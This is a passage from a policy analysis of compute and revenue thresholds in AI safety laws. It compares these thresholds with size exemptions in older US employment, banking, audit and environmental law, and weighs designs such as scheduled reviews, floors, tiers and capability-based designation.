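Amodei replied to the charge in August, writing that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost, which overstates the exemption in SB 53, since that bill gives such companies lighter duties. He also said that Anthropic favored more rigorous tests for frontier models than for others, which implies that some less advanced models would face tests too. But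 the rules he described would fall most heavily on companies like his own.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, goes further, saying a lower threshold would burden Anthropic most. His claim is plausible if he is comparing Anthropic only with other leading developers. If Sacks is right that their models take about 10^27 operations, the existing threshold already covers those models, and lowering it to 10^25 would mainly add Claude models. The claim is less convincing if it includes medium-sized developers, because compliance would cost them a larger share of their revenue.

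Many safety advocates accuse Anthropic of protecting itself in a different way. Zvi thinks the company fears a government that enforces rules against it more than one too weak to enforce them against anyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. If they are right, the bill would be a poor way to hurt rivals, because weak rules don't cost much to follow. Anthropic could still benefit from a light federal law and an end to stricter state ones, but so could most of its smaller competitors.

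Kahn argues that safety regulation doesn't necessarily destroy competition. He grants that big restaurant chains probably comply more easily with food safety rules, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. An AI regulator that tested models slowly could do more damage than a restaurant inspector, because a few months is a long time in AI. Sacks's complaint about queues at a "DMV for AI" is stronger than his claim about Anthropic's motives, and it also applies to large developers.

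### Telling a plan from a response to evidence

If a government does lower a threshold, people will disagree about whether it always meant to. Its stated reasons won't settle the matter, because anyone carrying out a plan would also cite the latest incident. These observations would help more:

| What to look at | A plan would predict | A response to evidence would predict | Record by December 2026 |
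|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Supporters seek a lower threshold before there is evidence about the models below it | They seek it after tests or an incident | Anthropic proposed 10^25 in June and disclosed its training figures in December |
| Company-size test | Supporters weaken it step by step | They keep it unless small companies' models become dangerous | Anthropic raised its proposed revenue cutoff fivefold |
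| Scope | Small developers get the full set of duties | They get only the duties that address the danger | No enacted change has extended duties to smaller models under an existing law |
| Harmless models | Thresholds stay put or fall | Officials also raise thresholds when covered models prove safe | The EU has not moved its 10^25 threshold |
| Private documents | Drafts or memos set out later stages for small developers | They discuss the evidence | Anthropic's leaked draft has little rulemaking power |

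The timing of Anthropic's proposal is ambiguous. It looks planned to outsiders, because the company asked for a lower threshold in June and gave its best reason six months later. But Anthropic knew in June how much compute its own models took, so it may have been responding to evidence that only it had. Publishing the figures with the proposal would have removed the doubt.

California may provide a better test when its Department of Technology makes its first recommendations, due by 1 January 2027. If the department cites models like Anthropic's and recommends lowering the compute threshold but not the $500 million revenue cutoff, it will be responding to evidence about large developers. If it also recommends lowering the revenue cutoff, without any sign that smaller companies' models are dangerous, Sacks will have a much stronger case.

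## What happened to size exemptions in other fields of regulation?

The AI laws are too new to show whether a size exemption lasts, but other American laws have exempted small employers, banks and polluters for decades. This section covers five thresholds, chosen because each changed in a different way and the changes are well documented. They are not a representative sample, since many thresholds have never moved and few people write about those. The cases can show how an exemption ends or grows, but not how likely an AI exemption is to do either.

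### Employers: from 100 employees to 15

Title VII of the *Civil Rights Act of 1964* bans employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress set the threshold at 25 employees but phased it in. Employers with fewer than 100 employees were exempt in the first year, those with fewer than 75 in the second, and those with fewer than 50 in the third, so a firm with 60 employees had two years to prepare.

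Aston (2004), in *Fair and Full Employment*, notes that Congress considered the figure of 100 both as a permanent threshold and as the first step in a gradual reduction. Senator Norris Cotton proposed making it permanent, arguing that hiring in a small business is a personal matter. Senator Everett Dirksen replied that this would leave a "gaping hole" in the law, and the Senate rejected Cotton's proposal. Legislators openly debated whether to start with large employers and later cover smaller ones. Some critics suspect supporters of AI laws of planning a similar expansion.

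Reformers soon wanted a threshold below 25 employees. *The Migrant Farmworkers’ Case for Eliminating Small-Firm Exemptions in Antidiscrimination Law*, a note in the Texas Law Review, traces their attempts. The first bill to lower the threshold to eight employees appeared in 1965. The House passed a similar bill in April 1966, but the Senate never acted on it, and several more failed over the next few years.

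The House took up the idea again in 1971. The AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, testified that "some of the worst discrimination in employment occurs in small establishments". A witness from the electronics company Motorola opposed the change, saying that it would overload the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, and that good practice would filter down to small firms anyway. The law already covered Motorola, so this testimony is a small piece of evidence against the idea that regulated companies try to extend rules to their smaller rivals.

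In the Senate, Sam Ervin tried to keep the threshold at 25 workers. Harrison Williams offered 15 as a compromise, and the Senate accepted it by 56 votes to 26. The *Equal Employment Opportunity Act of 1972* adopted the new threshold and gave employers with fewer than 25 workers another year before the law applied to them.

Of the five cases, Title VII best supports the expectation that exemptions will shrink. An employer with 20 workers was exempt in 1964 but lost its exemption within nine years. Reformers kept introducing bills and argued that discrimination was equally wrong at a firm of any size. They don't seem to have needed a dramatic incident at a small firm to succeed.

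But the threshold then stopped falling. More than 50 years later, the EEOC's *Coverage of Business/Private Employers* still gives 15 employees as the general rule. Aston would abolish the minimum. The Texas Law Review note would do so in stages, accepting a minimum of five as a "starting compromise" because abolition would be hard to pass. Congress has not yet lowered the minimum to five.

### Cash reports: inflation lowers the threshold

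American banks and some other businesses must report cash transactions that exceed $10,000 in a day, so that investigators can look for money laundering. The Treasury set that figure in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. By 2023, it would have taken about $72,880 to match the original threshold, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. The real value of the threshold had therefore fallen to:

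$10,000 × (10,000 ÷ 72,880) ≈ $1,370 in 1972 dollars

Inflation had the same effect as if the Treasury had cut the threshold by 86 percent, but nobody had to propose or defend a cut. This is the closest parallel to a fixed compute threshold, which covers more models as training runs grow.

The number of reports rose by about 62 percent between 2002 and 2023. Inflation probably accounts for only part of the increase. Congress and the Treasury also required more kinds of businesses to file reports and include more information in them. A company could therefore come under the rules even though the dollar figure never changed.

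Most of the extra reports seem to have been of little use. Businesses filed about 167 million between 2014 and 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4 percent of them through the government's main search system. GAO calculated that a threshold adjusted for inflation would have cut the number filed each year by at least 90 percent. It recommended reducing the number of unused reports, and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which runs the system, agreed.

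Credit unions asked for a higher threshold in April 2026, according to CU Times' *Credit Unions Encourage FinCEN to Raise Reporting Thresholds* (2026). A bill described by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. At $30,000, the threshold would still be worth less than half of what it was in 1972. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury was considering an increase in September.

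FinCEN has also lowered the threshold in places where it sees more danger. Since early 2025, it has ordered money-transfer, check-cashing and similar businesses in some communities near the Mexican border to report cash transactions well below $10,000. Each order lasts at most 180 days, but FinCEN keeps issuing new ones. The latest, which runs until March 2027, sets the threshold at $1,000 in parts of eight counties in Texas and New Mexico, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). These orders resemble the European Commission's power to designate a single AI model, since they remove an exemption where officials have a specific reason and leave the general threshold unchanged.

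In 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed a broader cut, under which financial institutions would collect information on certain transfers of $250 or more, instead of $3,000. Cryptocurrency groups objected that this would expose ordinary payments to surveillance. The agencies withdrew the proposal in November 2026, saying that more than five years had passed and the industry had changed, according to The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026).

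### Banks: from $50 billion to $250 billion

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which put every bank holding company with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. In 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. The House voted for the change by 258 to 159 and the Senate by 67 to 31, according to NYU's *“Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act” is Enacted*.

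The threshold rose to $100 billion as soon as the law took effect (Federal Reserve, 2018) and to $250 billion later. The Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* counted five American banks with assets between $50 billion and $100 billion, and 11 between $100 billion and $250 billion. The five smaller banks became exempt automatically, but the Federal Reserve could still apply most of the stricter rules to any of the 11 if it judged that this would help keep the bank or the financial system safe.

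The five smaller banks were also only partly exempt, because they still had to keep a risk committee. Congress thus replaced a single threshold with three levels of regulation, much as SB 53 imposes lighter duties on AI developers with lower revenue.

Inflation can't explain the threshold's fivefold increase in eight years. Supporters argued that Dodd-Frank had been an overcorrection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)*. The threshold was a response to the financial crisis, and the case for keeping it that low weakened as the crisis receded.

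After Silicon Valley Bank later failed, the Federal Reserve mainly blamed bad management and supervisors who failed to act, according to the online encyclopedia article *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act*. In the same review, the Fed also found that loosening Dodd-Frank had made the weaknesses in supervision worse. The higher threshold may therefore have done some harm, although it is hard to separate from the effects of the bank's own mistakes.

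### Audits: a delay that became permanent

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies that sell shares to the public to check their internal controls, the procedures that keep their accounts accurate. Under section 404(b), an outside auditor must then give an opinion on those controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, gave more time to comply to small companies, mostly those whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million.

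| When the SEC acted | Small companies' new deadline: fiscal years ending on or after |
|---|---|
| March 2005 | 15 July 2006 |
| December 2006 | 15 December 2008 |
| June 2008 | 15 December 2009 |
| October 2009 | 15 June 2010 |

Law Journal Newsletters' *One More Year* (2005) gives the first date, and the SEC's *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting in Exchange Act Periodic Reports* (2008) gives the next two. The SEC said the fourth delay would be the last. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted these companies in a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, as Pillsbury's *Dodd-Frank Act Exempts Non-Accelerated Filers* describes.

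The exemption covered 5,518 of the 9,092 companies that filed annual reports for 2009, or about 61 percent, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *The ABCs of Sarbanes-Oxley 404*. The exempt companies still had to assess their own controls, so investors lost only the outside check.

Each delay had a plausible reason. When the SEC announced the last one, it said small companies and their auditors needed more time to prepare, and that investors who wanted an auditor's assurance would have to wait longer. But the delays also gave opponents of the rule time to win a permanent exemption. The House passed one in December 2009, six months before the final deadline. The Center for Audit Quality objected that the rule protected investors, according to The Accountant. The group represents auditors, who had a financial interest in keeping the rule, but it failed to stop the exemption.

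In 2020, the SEC voted three to one to extend the exemption to more companies with annual revenue below $100 million, as Cooley's *SEC Amends ‘Accelerated Filer’ Definition to Exempt Low-Revenue Smaller Reporting Companies* (2020) explains. In May 2026, it proposed expanding the exemption further by requiring the audit only for companies whose publicly traded shares had been worth at least $2 billion for two years in a row, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). The SEC estimates that this would newly exempt 26.7 percent of the companies that report to it, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*.

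Congress wrote a law for every listed company, a regulator let small ones delay compliance, and the delay became an exemption that later spread to larger companies. This is almost the reverse of what critics of AI exemptions expect. Dodd-Frank also shows that a crisis doesn't always lead to stricter rules for everyone, since it put big banks under heavier supervision but released small companies from an audit.

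### Greenhouse gases: a phase-in that a court stopped

The Clean Air Act requires many large sources of air pollution to get a permit, and sets the thresholds in tons of pollution per year. These thresholds would have covered a great many ordinary buildings if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had applied them to carbon dioxide. The EPA instead issued its Tailoring Rule, which set much higher thresholds for greenhouse gases. The agency planned to start with the largest sources and consider smaller ones later.

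In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA could not replace numbers that Congress had written into the statute. It also ruled that the agency could not require a source to get one of these permits solely because of its greenhouse gas emissions. The EPA could still require controls on greenhouse gases at sources that needed a permit because of other pollutants.

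The EPA did intend to look at smaller sources after larger ones, which supports critics who say that regulators plan in stages. But the plan was public, and it failed because the agency lacked the legal power to carry it out. Small sources whose only significant pollution was carbon dioxide ended up with a more secure exemption than the EPA had offered them.

### Why some thresholds fell and others rose

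| Threshold | What happened | Who or what caused it | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII, first four years | 100 employees to 25 | A schedule in the statute | Narrower |
| Title VII, 1972 | 25 employees to 15 | Congress | Narrower |
| Cash reports | $10,000 since 1972 | Inflation | Narrower in real terms |
| Dodd-Frank bank supervision | $50 billion to $250 billion | Congress | Wider |
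| Sarbanes-Oxley audits | Temporary delay to permanent exemption | The SEC, then Congress | Wider |
| Greenhouse-gas permits | Planned extension to smaller sources | The EPA, then the Supreme Court | The extension never happened |

The clearest contrast is between the first four years of Title VII and the audit rule. Both set dates when small organizations' exemptions were supposed to end. Congress wrote the Title VII dates into the statute, so anyone who wanted a delay had to persuade both houses. The SEC could postpone its own deadline by a vote of its commissioners, and it did so repeatedly. A promise to extend a rule to smaller organizations later seems much more likely to be kept if a legislature sets the date and nobody else can postpone it.

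None of the AI laws described earlier has a schedule for lowering its threshold. This is weak evidence that the legislatures did not plan to cover small developers later. A legislature with a firm plan could have written the steps into the law, as Congress did in 1964, but it could also have left them out to avoid a fight.

Indexing the cash-reporting threshold, or automatically adjusting it for inflation, would have prevented most of the change in the rule. Without indexing, opponents of the change have to win a new decision just to keep the threshold at its original real value. Banks and credit unions are well organized and have a good argument for raising it, but it was still $10,000 in September 2026. That is a discouraging precedent for AI developers who expect to win a higher compute threshold whenever the old one becomes outdated.

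Organized groups influence size exemptions but don't decide the outcome. Labor unions helped narrow the Title VII exemption and cryptocurrency groups helped defeat the $250 proposal, but auditors failed to stop the audit exemption. Who an exemption harms may matter more. Workers at small firms could point to discrimination they had already suffered, while an investor in a small company may never learn that an audit would have caught a problem. Until something goes wrong, people at risk from a dangerous small AI model are more like the investors.

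Congress set the $50 billion threshold after the 2008 crisis, then raised it once the danger seemed remote. The AI proposals that followed the attacks in the summer of 2026 could follow the same pattern, with strict rules at first and pressure to relax them several years later.

### Staying just below a threshold

A threshold can also discourage growth. If crossing it suddenly raises costs, some companies that would have grown past it will stop just short, which economists call bunching. The best-known example is in France, where many labor rules have applied to firms with 50 or more employees, and unusually many firms have just under 50.

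Economists measure bunching by comparing the number of firms of each size with the number expected without a threshold. Normally, the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. If there are too many firms with 49 employees and too few with 50 or slightly more, rules that start at 50 are the likely cause. The difference between the actual and expected numbers helps economists estimate how costly firms think the rules are. But it doesn't prove that firms hired fewer people, because some may have used contractors or misreported their headcount.

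Regional banks may also have limited their growth to avoid stricter supervision before the 2018 law, according to a Mondaq article about the law. The claim comes from lawyers and isn't backed by measurements, but it is plausible because a bank with $49 billion in assets would have faced a large new cost for a small amount of growth.

People also avoid the cash-reporting threshold by splitting a large transaction into several smaller ones. In 1987, the Treasury responded by requiring banks to add up related transactions made on the same day. That made the threshold harder to avoid but the rule more complicated. GAO found that banks were sometimes unsure which transactions to combine, and that some combined reports were of no use to investigators because they concerned unrelated people.

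An employer can sometimes stay below a threshold without changing anything, because of how the law counts workers. Title VII covers an employer only if it has enough workers on each working day for at least 20 weeks of the year. Congress added the 20-week rule partly to exclude seasonal work. A farm that employs 200 people for a 15-week harvest and ten for the rest of the year is therefore exempt. Similarly, a distilled model can fall below a compute threshold mainly because the law doesn't count the compute used to train the model it was distilled from.

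A developer could stay just below a compute threshold quite cheaply. If it stopped training at 9 × 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, it would give up 10 percent of its compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, better methods would make up for that loss in about five weeks:

log(1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ log 3 ≈ 0.096 years

A frontier company would lose much more by staying below the threshold for several years. If its rivals' training runs grew by a factor of 4.5 each year, the rivals would be using about 20 times as much compute after two years. Bunching is therefore more likely among companies that don't need the largest models.

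Outsiders can't yet measure whether this happens. The French method needs accurate figures for a large number of firms, and AI developers usually keep their training compute secret. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train doesn't show that it was avoiding the threshold, particularly since the company wants the threshold lowered.

### How compute differs from employees and assets

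Compute changes much faster than the measures in these older laws. Prices rose by a factor of about 7.3 between 1972 and 2023, or about 4 percent a year. If the compute used in the largest AI training runs grows 4.5 times a year, it increases by the same factor in about 16 months. The cash-reporting threshold took half a century to become badly outdated, and the Treasury could neglect it for a decade with little harm. If a legislature neglected a compute threshold for even two years, the threshold could end up covering a very different group of models.

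The older measures are also more closely related to the harm a law is meant to prevent. An employer with ten workers can discriminate against only a limited number of people, and a small bank usually does less damage than a large one when it fails, so it is easier to accept that the law will miss some bad behavior below the threshold. But a small AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon might harm as many people as a large one. If such models exist, the usual case for a size exemption is much weaker, even though compliance would be just as hard for small developers.

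Inflation only makes a fixed dollar threshold stricter over time, and the remedy is to raise the number. A fixed compute threshold also becomes more lenient as training methods improve. A headcount threshold doesn't loosen in this way, since a firm with 14 employees today is no more able to discriminate than one with 14 employees was in 1972.

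## Can a threshold follow the risk in both directions?

Lawmakers can raise a fixed compute threshold to exempt more harmless models or lower it to cover more dangerous ones, but they can't do both at once. They may therefore want a threshold that adjusts automatically, or rules that depend less on a single number. Small developers want to know whether the rules will tighten later, while the public needs protection from any small model that turns out to be dangerous.

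An example helps compare the designs. A start-up earns $40 million a year, spends $60 million a year on AI research and development, and trains two open-weight models with 2 × 10^25 FLOP each. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the compute for each model costs about $14 million. In tests, one model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems. The other is no better at hacking than models anyone can already download. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP exempts both models. The EU's threshold of 10^25 covers both, although the start-up might rebut the presumption for the second.

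### Criteria for a threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by experts whom Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, says a threshold can measure the developer (its revenue or headcount), the cost of building the model, the model's test results, or its impact, such as its number of commercial users. The report advises choosing the measure that fits the law's purpose. Revenue suits a law meant to spare start-ups, while test results suit one meant to prevent misuse.

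They then ask how early a developer can know the figure, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Developers can know compute earlier than test results.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI writing in their own names, commented on the draft in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They suggest also asking how closely the measure tracks risk, how easily companies can evade it, how clearly companies can tell whether it covers them, and whether it will stay accurate. They call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" and expect legislators to leave it out unless someone argues for it.

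### Tying the threshold to the frontier

A frontier-relative threshold could cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. If David Sacks is right that the leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, this threshold is now 10^26 and both of the start-up's models are exempt. It would have covered them when the largest run was 2 × 10^26. If the largest run grows 4.5 times a year, that was about 13 months earlier:

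log 5 ÷ log 4.5 ≈ 1.07 years

This design suits small developers because the rules apply to them only if they get close to the leading companies. The regulator's workload also stays steady in Kumar and Manning's forecast. But the public loses protection from older and smaller models without anyone checking that they are safe. One company can also raise the threshold for everyone else. If it trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 10^27, and a developer planning a run of 5 × 10^26 would no longer have any duties.

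An index based on "effective compute" moves the threshold the other way. Pistillo and colleagues discuss a threshold of 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency, which works like a price in 2023 dollars. If efficiency triples every year, the start-up's models each count as 27 times as much compute by 2026, or 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023 terms, and the law covers both. It also covers any model trained with more than about 3.7 × 10^23 actual operations, which would cost roughly $260,000 at 2024 prices. Few small developers would stay exempt for long. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to calculate effective compute, and the index doesn't account for improvements in society's defenses.

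The May 2024 version of SB 1047 took a similar approach, using general performance. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) explains that the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. The second test might have covered both of the start-up's models, since it was based on general performance, not hacking.

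### Scheduled reviews in both directions

A legislature can instead set a number and have an agency review it at fixed intervals and raise or lower it as needed. Fixed intervals seem to matter, since a survey cited by Pistillo and colleagues found that US federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear deadline, such as "at least every X years". All the agencies said that reviews had led to real improvements at least some of the time.

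The EU's experience also supports a deadline. The Commission has no fixed date for reviewing its 10^25 threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change. In a study for the Commission's research service, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose regular review periods and continuing assessment by regulators and experts.

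For the start-up, California's law would cover both models if a review lowered the threshold to 10^25, but neither if the review kept or raised it. Arnold and Bernardo acknowledge that companies may find such changes hard to plan for and that legislators may fear an agency will extend the law too far. They recommend a predictable timetable, notice, a chance to comment and a "purpose clause" that limits future changes. The clause might allow the agency to add only models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase a named risk. It could also require the agency to remove models it is confident pose little risk.

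According to Bullock and colleagues, an ordinary federal rule change takes between several months and several years, and White House review of an important rule typically adds several months. In 18 months, the largest training run could grow more than ninefold. Congress could let an agency change the threshold first and take comments afterwards, which would help the public if a new danger appeared suddenly, but small developers would lose the warning they most want.

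An agency may also need to change what it measures. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could theoretically perform per second. The government had to revise the number repeatedly as ordinary computers got faster. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and Bullock and colleagues say the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years. They warn that an agency that can update only a compute number may be unable to switch to another measure, especially since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a capability-based definition that can change over time.

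### A floor under the number

A legislature can let an agency lower the threshold, but only to a set floor. If the floor were 10^25, the agency could cover both of the start-up's models, but if it were 5 × 10^25, covering either one would require a new law.

A floor helps small developers plan, because a company that never trains a model above 10^25 FLOP would know that only the legislature could end its exemption, however worried the agency became. A floor might also make the agency's power easier to defend in court, since Bullock and colleagues expect that judges could come to demand clearer guidance from Congress when it delegates important decisions to an agency.

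But the public's protection would not last. If efficiency triples every year, another developer could match the start-up's dangerous model with less than 10^25 FLOP within about eight months, and the agency would have no power to respond. The legislature could set the floor much lower, but then it would reassure fewer developers.

### Exemptions that expire

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so those who want to keep the rule have to win a new vote. If the clause applies to developers' duties, supporters of regulation need that vote to keep the duties in force. If it applies to the exemption, small developers need it to avoid becoming covered.

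Suppose California's exemption for models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations ended on 1 January 2030. Both of the start-up's models would be exempt until that day, and both would be covered afterwards if the start-up still offered them. A small developer would have several years to prepare but no lasting exemption. Until the deadline, the law would not protect the public from the dangerous model, which the start-up could publish long before then.

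Expiry is more useful when it applies to exemptions for individual models. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that regulators could exempt models that meet certain conditions, either temporarily or permanently. A model might qualify if it had been in use for months without materially adding to a particular risk, or if people had stopped using it. The regulator would have to review a temporary exemption after new tests or new ways of using the model became available.

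### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes making the company, rather than the model, the main test of whether the law applies. Its sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The statute's duties could then extend to all of the developer's risky activities.

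Supporters of a threshold based on a company's spending expect it to need fewer updates, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the models do. Legislators without technical training can also follow those changes more easily. Some dangers don't come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large one.

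Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. Regulating the company rather than each model also avoids arguments about when a modified model counts as a new one. The company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and report major decisions in between.

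A large company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that any such attempt would be obvious.

The start-up spends 6 percent of the threshold amount, so both its models are exempt. Of all the designs, this one probably gives small developers the most security, but it gives the public no protection from their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that they "do not have any very good answer" if dangerous abilities spread to many models well behind the frontier. They suggest that a separate set of rules might work if only a few such companies had the dangerous models. They argue that limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt the limits would work without close international cooperation.

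The California experts are more skeptical of company thresholds. They point out that small organizations, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models. They also worry that general measures of company size would cover large firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. Counting only AI spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do, solves the second problem but not the first. Arnold and Bernardo also prefer compute thresholds for now, combined with other measures.

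A hybrid would apply company-wide duties to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step. The hybrid would still exempt the start-up unless it later trained a model above that threshold.

### Designating single models

Under a designation system based on test results, the regulator tells the developer what the tests found, gives it time to respond, and issues a decision that the developer can appeal. The start-up then has full duties for its dangerous model but stays exempt for its harmless one.

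The appeal matters because most of the models that fail a first test may be harmless. Suppose that a regulator tests 50 models with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, about the number in Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026. Three are dangerous. The test flags all three, but also flags 10 percent of the others by mistake:

3 + (0.1 × 47) ≈ 8 models

About five of the eight flagged models are harmless. If the test costs $100,000 per model, the regulator spends $5 million on the first round, plus the cost of having experts examine the eight. The same system would cost much more for biological threats, which are harder to test for automatically.

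Designation can also discourage testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous test results trigger legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for dangerous properties or disclose them. They would consider duties for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities, but only with caution, because researchers still disagree about which abilities matter and what would prove that a model has them. A regulator could reduce the incentive problem by requiring the same test for every model above a certain amount of compute, so that developers couldn't avoid the duties by choosing not to test.

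Arnold and Bernardo suggest generally exempting open-source models, but allowing a restriction if the evidence showed that the models materially increased a specific risk, that milder measures would not control it, and that the restriction went no further than necessary. The start-up's dangerous model might meet this demanding standard today. But if a rival had already published a model that was equally good at hacking, the regulator would have trouble showing that the start-up's model added much risk.

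### Duties in tiers

Tiered rules use several thresholds instead of one, and place more duties on developers of models in higher tiers. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2024 proposal by the Center for AI Policy, would have required developers of lower-compute models to register them in advance and run benchmarks. Developers of higher-compute models would have had to submit a safety plan and get a permit before training or deployment.

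If compute alone decides the tier, the start-up has the same duties for both of its models, but a test can separate them. For example, a law might require notice and an automated cyber test for any model above 10^25 FLOP, and stricter safeguards only for models that fail. Arnold and Bernardo favor pairing compute with capability tests in this way. They also suggest that smaller companies could make some reports without running the same evaluations as large ones.

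Small developers no longer face a sudden jump from no duties to all of them, so they have less reason to keep their models just below a threshold. But critics who expect regulation to expand could object that start-ups would already be regulated, and that a legislature could gradually add duties to the lowest tier. A floor on the compute threshold would not prevent this, so the statute would also have to limit what the agency could require in that tier.

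### Models already released

A legislature that lowers a threshold could keep the exemption for models released before the change. Developers could then publish a model without worrying that a later law would impose duties they hadn't planned for. But both of the start-up's models would stay exempt, including the dangerous one.

For open-weight models, this protection reduces public safety less than it seems to. Once people have downloaded the dangerous model, the start-up can't take it back or add filters to their copies, whatever the law requires. It could still stop offering new downloads, warn software companies about the flaws the model can find, and report attacks. A narrower protection could excuse the start-up from redesigning an old model but keep these duties. If the start-up also runs the model on its own servers, it can add filters there, so there is less reason to exempt that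 service.

A law that protects old models also has to define what counts as a new model. The start-up might fine-tune the dangerous model every month and call each version an update. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a general weakness of rules based on models, because requiring new disclosures after every small change would be unworkable, while a looser definition could miss an important change.

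Nobody can recall published weights, so the most useful tests happen before release. Pistillo and colleagues say that open-weight models may justify a lower threshold for at least some duties, partly for this reason and partly because other people can train them further. A designation system would also have to bar the start-up from publishing the model during an appeal. Otherwise the start-up could lose the appeal after thousands of people had copied the model. The law could protect the start-up from a long delay by requiring the regulator to decide within, say, 30 days.

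### The options compared

The table assumes that California's 10^26 threshold is the starting point.

| Option | Dangerous model | Harmless model | Small developer's security | Public's protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the largest run | Exempt | Exempt | High, unless it nears the frontier | Falls as the frontier rises |
| Scheduled review | Covered if the agency lowers the number far enough | Same | Notice, but no guarantee | Depends on the agency |
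| Floor of 10^25 | Agency may cover it | Same | High below the floor | None below the floor |
| Exemption that expires | Exempt, then covered | Same | Ends on a known date | Begins on that date |
| Company threshold of $1 billion | Exempt | Exempt | High | None from small companies' models |
| Designation after tests | Covered | Exempt | Notice and appeal | Good if tests come before release |
| Tiers based on compute | Light duties | Light duties | No sudden jump in duties | Some information |
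| Tiers with a test | Full duties | Light duties | Depends on limits to the lowest tier | Good if tests come before release |
| Protection for released models | Keeps its exemption | Keeps its exemption | High for existing models | Limited to new models |

Only the options that use tests of dangerous abilities treat the two models differently. The others can change how many models a law covers, but they treat models alike if the same company trained them with the same compute.

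A legislature could combine several options. It might require notice and a publicly funded cyber test before the release of any model above 10^25, and prevent the agency from lowering that number. Full duties would apply only to models that fail the test and to companies spending more than $1 billion. The start-up would have to wait a few weeks to publish its harmless model and could not publish the dangerous one without further safeguards.

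This combination would still miss the 32-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, which could help someone build a biological weapon. Covering it would mean lowering the testing threshold to about 10^24 and adding a biology test. Far more small developers would then have to notify the regulator and wait for results, even though most of their models would pass.
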